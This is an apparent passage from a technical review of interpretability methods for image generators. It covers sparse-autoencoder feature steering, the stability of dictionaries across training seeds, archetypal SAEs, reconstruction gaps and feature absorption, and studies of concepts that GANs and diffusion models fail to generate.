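Xu and colleagues tried this on 1,000 cases, made of 100 descriptions with ten source prompts each. The descriptions cover colour, material, texture, local appearance, and state or shape, such as opening a closed umbrella. Half of the prompts leave the attribute open and half specify a conflicting one. A segmentation model outlines the object, and the program adds the feature's direction inside the outline at every denoising step:

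$$h'_{t,p}=h_{t,p}+M_p\,\rho\,R(t)\,\hat u .$$

M_p is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside, R(t) is the typical length of an activation at step t, and û is the decoder direction scaled to length one. When the strength ρ is 0.5, the added vector is half as long as a typical activation.

The score is the gain in SigLIP 2 similarity between the description and the edited area. For comparison, the researchers generated the target picture from a full prompt and took the dense direction between the two pictures' average activations in the outlined area. Retrieval does not use the target picture. The table gives gains in thousandths for the 15 dictionaries at layer 14. SANA is the many-step teacher of SANA-Sprint and uses SANA-Sprint's dictionaries.

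| Generator | Direct, average | Contrastive, average | Contrastive, best dictionary | Dense direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 21.8 | 30.6 | 33.4 | 38.8 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 17.9 | 19.9 | 22.6 | 29.0 |
| SANA | 19.8 | 28.4 | 30.0 | 34.8 |

The best dictionary reached 86 percent of the dense direction's gain on SANA and SANA-Sprint, and 78 percent on Nitro. The averages over dictionaries were 82 percent for SANA, 79 percent for SANA-Sprint and 69 percent for Nitro. This is notable compared with RIEBench, where feature edits used at least 40 features. The dictionaries did not contain the edits better than the dense direction did. The best one on SANA-Sprint changed the rest of the picture more (an LPIPS of 0.166 against 0.147), although the best one on Nitro changed it slightly less.

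The gains look better than a user would get because of how the researchers chose the edit strength, ρ. For each case and random seed, the program made ten pictures with ρ from 0.05 to 1.5 and kept the one with the highest gain. The highest of ten noisy scores tends to be positive even if the edit does nothing useful. If the ten scores were independent and averaged zero, the highest would be about 1.5 standard deviations above zero. The ten pictures share a direction and a starting noise, so the inflation is probably smaller, but how much smaller is unknown because the benchmark has no control with randomly chosen features.

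The dense direction got the same treatment, but the ratio can still be inflated. If the true gains were 10 for the feature and 20 for the dense direction, and choosing the strength afterwards added 10 to each, the ratio would rise from 50 to 67 percent. SigLIP 2 is also used to select the feature, choose the strength and score the picture, so an edit that raises its similarity without looking right to a person would go unnoticed. I would treat 86 percent as the most one feature can do when someone uses the scores to tune its strength for each picture.

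Dictionaries with more searchable features did not always produce higher gains. The three weakest dictionaries on each generator were also the three with the fewest searchable features. Among the other 12, those with more searchable features tended to have higher gains on the two SANA models, though sometimes only weakly (rank correlations of 0.14 to 0.69), and lower gains on Nitro (−0.76 to −0.48). On Nitro, for example, an L1 dictionary with 1,583 searchable features gained 22.6, while a TopK dictionary with 18,173 gained 17.7.

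A small test of concept coverage used ten artistic styles. Suppressing a single feature for a style removed that style from 54 percent of pictures on SANA-Sprint and 44 percent on Nitro, compared with 3.5 and 1.2 percent when the feature belonged to another style. SAeUron removed the style from 97 percent, but its training images contained the styles being tested. The generators and classifiers differ, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the suspicion that a dictionary trained on general images isolates styles less well. Results also varied by style. On SANA-Sprint, suppression worked well for mosaics and barely at all for neon lines, and on Nitro the pattern was reversed.

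Xu and colleagues found one feature for nudity. On 118 held-out images, a random nude picture scored higher on this feature than a random non-nude picture 98 percent of the time. They used the feature only for detection.

### Two runs, two dictionaries

All 150 SAEs came from a single training seed, so it is unknown whether a second run would have produced the same red feature. Evidence from other models suggests that one can't count on it. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained dictionaries on vision models several times, changing only the random seed, and measured how well two dictionaries match:

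$$\mathrm{Stability}=\max_{\pi}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\cdot f'_{\pi(i)} .$$

Here f_i and f′_i are the unit-length directions of the two dictionaries, and π pairs each direction in one with a different direction in the other (flipping its sign if that improves the match). A stability of 1 means that the runs found the same directions in a different order. The table gives the results for dictionaries of 2,000 concepts on DINOv2, and its last column shows how far the directions lie from real activations.

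| Method | Variance explained | Stability | Distance from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 | 0.06 |

Fel and colleagues take the TopK figure to mean that roughly half the concepts recur and the other half are new, but the average could be the same if every feature had a mediocre match. In language models, the matches do fall into two groups. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched it to the same feature in the other run, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two runs shared 42 percent of their features on a small model, Pythia 160M, and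 30 percent on Llama 3 8B with a larger dictionary. TopK was again less stable than an L1 penalty.

Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so any one run evidently misses some good features. For example, one feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other run had no similar feature. Shared features were more interpretable on average. Training more dictionaries reduces the proportion of unshared features slowly. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of a dictionary's features still appeared in none of the other dictionaries.

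Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar effect of the number of active features, with about 64 percent of features stable when 64 were active at a time, 56 percent with 128, and almost none with 256. Widening the dictionary and activating more features at a time, two of the usual ways to raise explained variance, therefore also make the dictionary's contents more arbitrary.

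The instability may matter less than it appears from these counts. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that stable features account for most of the reconstruction and that removing an unstable one has little effect. It also uses a synthetic model to show how unstable features can reflect something real. If a layer stores some content in a plane, many pairs of directions within that plane describe the content equally well, so every run finds the same plane but picks a different pair. The plane is then a reliable finding, but a researcher would be wrong to treat one of those directions as a concept.

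Single units avoid this problem. Anyone who dissects the same trained network gets the same units, and only the labels can vary.

### Anchoring the dictionary to the data

An ordinary SAE can point its decoder directions anywhere. An archetypal SAE builds each direction as a weighted average of real activations, with weights that are never negative and sum to one. Using every activation would be too expensive, so Fel and colleagues summarise ImageNet's activations as 32,000 cluster centres, the rows of a matrix C, and learn only the weights W. The relaxed version adds a small correction Λ of limited size:

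$$D = WC+\Lambda .$$

The relaxed version explains about as much variance as TopK and is far more stable. Part of that stability may come from initialisation. In the published code, W starts as an identity matrix, so every direction begins at one of the cluster centres. If all the runs used the same centres, they also began with the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about SAEs for Gemma 2, which had features that matched well between layers but had all started from the same seed. Computing new centres for each run would show whether the shared start contributes to the stability.

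A dictionary can also be stable and wrong. Fel and colleagues therefore asked whether it contains directions that the model is known to use, namely the weight vectors v_i with which a classifier's last layer recognises its c classes:

$$\mathrm{Plausibility}=\frac1c\sum_{i=1}^{c}\max_j\; v_i\cdot f_j .$$

This measure is concept coverage with the list of concepts taken from the model itself. On a vision transformer, TopK scored 0.13 with 512 features and 0.29 with 32,000, and the relaxed archetypal SAE reached 0.50. On ConvNeXt, a convolutional classifier, TopK stayed at 0.17 at every size and the relaxed archetypal SAE reached 0.56. The dictionary may still contain classes that the score misses, because a classifier's weights, like an SAE's encoder, are tuned to tell a class apart from others and may not point in the same direction as the one that represents it.

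In another test, the researchers made collages of four objects, such as gems, drawn from a set of 9 to 20, and trained dictionaries with exactly one feature per object. On DINOv2, the best feature for each object predicted whether it was present with 81 percent accuracy in the TopK dictionary and 94 percent in the relaxed archetypal SAE. With 20 objects, always answering "absent" would be right 80 percent of the time, so the TopK dictionary barely separated the objects.

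The archetypal dictionary for DINOv2 also contained concepts that few people would have listed. One feature was active on barbers but not on their clients, and another on the shadows beneath dogs.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Even the archetypal SAE left 11 percent of DINOv2's variance unexplained, and SharedSAE left 40 percent in SDXL. Some of this remainder may be noise, but in the attribution graphs for FLUX, error terms accounted for 30 percent of the influence on image features, so later layers use part of what the dictionaries miss.

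The remainder probably includes concepts too rare to get their own feature, because learning a direction needed in one picture out of a million hardly lowers the training error. It may also include content that doesn't suit a sparse code, such as the position of a patch, which is present everywhere. Paulo and Belrose cite research suggesting that some features are not straight directions, in which case an SAE can only approximate them. When an activation contains more concepts than the SAE can represent at once, the weakest go into the remainder even though the dictionary includes them.

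When Xu and colleagues suppress a style, they add the remainder back unchanged, as SAeUron does. This protects the picture, but any part of the style in the remainder survives. The same would hold for a concept removed for safety.

High explained variance doesn't guarantee separate features either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two concepts always occur together in the training data, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Suppose horses and saddles always appear together in the data. A single feature whose direction is the sum of the horse and saddle directions reconstructs these activations perfectly, using one active entry instead of two. The dictionary would then explain all the variance without having a separate feature for saddles.

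Concepts that overlap only partly cause a related problem. If d is the direction for dogs and s is the direction for spots, a Dalmatian gives d + s. A small dictionary might have one feature for dogs. A larger one has room for a Dalmatian feature along d + s, and using it alone is sparser than using separate features for dogs and spots, so training encourages it. Feature splitting occurs when a wider dictionary replaces a general feature with several specific ones. If the general feature survives but stays off in cases that a specific one covers, this is called feature absorption, and the dog feature would be off for Dalmatians. Paulo and Belrose describe a language-model example in which a feature for words starting with L could fail on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature.

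A dictionary with 18,000 features in use doesn't contain 18,000 concepts, and a wider one may only divide the same concepts more finely. Counting only concepts that a single feature matches well misses those split across several features, which is why Klotz and colleagues matched groups of features to their annotations. Absorption is harder to notice. If a dog feature misses Dalmatians, its top images would still all show dogs, and only someone who tested it on Dalmatians would find the problem. A second SAE, trained on the decoder directions of the first, can also split the first SAE's features into more specific parts. Paulo and Belrose therefore regard an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

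### Objects that never appear

Every measure so far takes the model's activations as given. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, looked for things that are common in the training photographs and missing from the generated pictures. They ran a segmentation model with 336 classes on 10,000 images of each kind and compared how many pixels each class occupied. A single number, the Fréchet Segmentation Distance, sums up the differences:

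$$\mathrm{FSD}=\|\mu_g-\mu_t\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_g+\Sigma_t-2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_t)^{1/2}\big).$$

The vectors μ hold the average pixel count for each class in generated (g) and training (t) images, and the matrices Σ hold the covariances. For bedrooms, the distance was 428 for WGAN-GP, 85 for Progressive GAN and 23 for StyleGAN, the newest of the three. Two different samples of real bedrooms were 5.6 apart, so even StyleGAN's difference was well above chance. The comparison by class shows that Progressive GAN generated too few people, cushions, carpets and lamps in its bedrooms, and too few people, cars and fences around its churches.

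Drawing too few people might just mean that the generator rarely starts down that path. To see whether it could draw a particular person at all, Bau and colleagues tried to make it reproduce real photographs. Finding a random input that yields a given photograph proved too hard, so they searched for the output r of an early layer that brings the later layers, G_f, closest to the photograph x:

$$r^{*}=\arg\min_r\;\ell\big(G_f(r),x\big).$$

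Here ℓ measures the difference between two images. G_f can make every image that the full generator can, so if G_f cannot make an image, neither can the full generator. A second network was trained to provide a first guess for r, which was then refined while keeping r close to values that the early layers would produce.

The generator left the missing objects out entirely rather than blurring or deforming them, and filled in the rest of the scene as if a large figure or a fence had never stood there. The bedroom generator turned a photograph of a dining table with a white cloth into a bed with a white sheet. The search reproduced the generator's own pictures with more than 99 percent accuracy, which is good evidence that these failures come from the generator and not the search. That evidence is a little weaker for photographs, because the network that supplies the first guess was trained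 on generated images.

Dissecting the generator's units would not have shown this, because a generator might produce people through a mixture of units even if it has no "person" unit, or it might have such a unit that almost never activates.

The nearest equivalent for diffusion models uses a dictionary, but not one trained on the generator. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, took 10,000 real images with their captions and had four models (Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky) generate a picture from each caption. They passed the real and generated pictures through DINOv2 and a relaxed archetypal SAE with 32,000 features, then compared each feature's average activation ξ_k in the two sets:

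$$\delta(k)=\sigma\big(\mathbb E_{\text{generated}}[\xi_k]-\mathbb E_{\text{real}}[\xi_k]\big).$$

Here σ is the logistic function, so a concept that is equally active in both sets scores 0.5. A concept counts as suppressed if δ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if δ is above 0.9. Bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents were suppressed, and palm trees, wooden backgrounds and dark shadows under animals were exaggerated. Only Kandinsky failed to draw pans. The two versions of Stable Diffusion had similar gaps (a correlation of 0.82), but PixArt and Kandinsky differed more from version 1.5 (correlations of 0.41 and 0.46).

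The dictionary replaces the fixed list of 336 classes, so it can pick up concepts such as white space on a page, which a list of objects would lack. But the study can only find concepts that DINOv2 represents and the SAE has isolated, as Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge. The cutoff of δ < 0.1 also seems to favour common or strongly active concepts. Activations can't be negative, so a feature's average in the real images must be above 2.2 for δ to fall below 0.1. A rare concept with an average of 0.5 could be completely absent from the generated images and still have a δ of 0.38. Rare concepts nevertheless tended to show the larger discrepancies.

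The study also lacks the step in which the GAN researchers tried to reproduce a photograph. A disc may be missing from a picture because the caption was vague, and a better prompt might bring it back. A small gap isn't always a good sign either, because some generated pictures had almost the same concepts as the real ones only because the model had copied a template from its training data.
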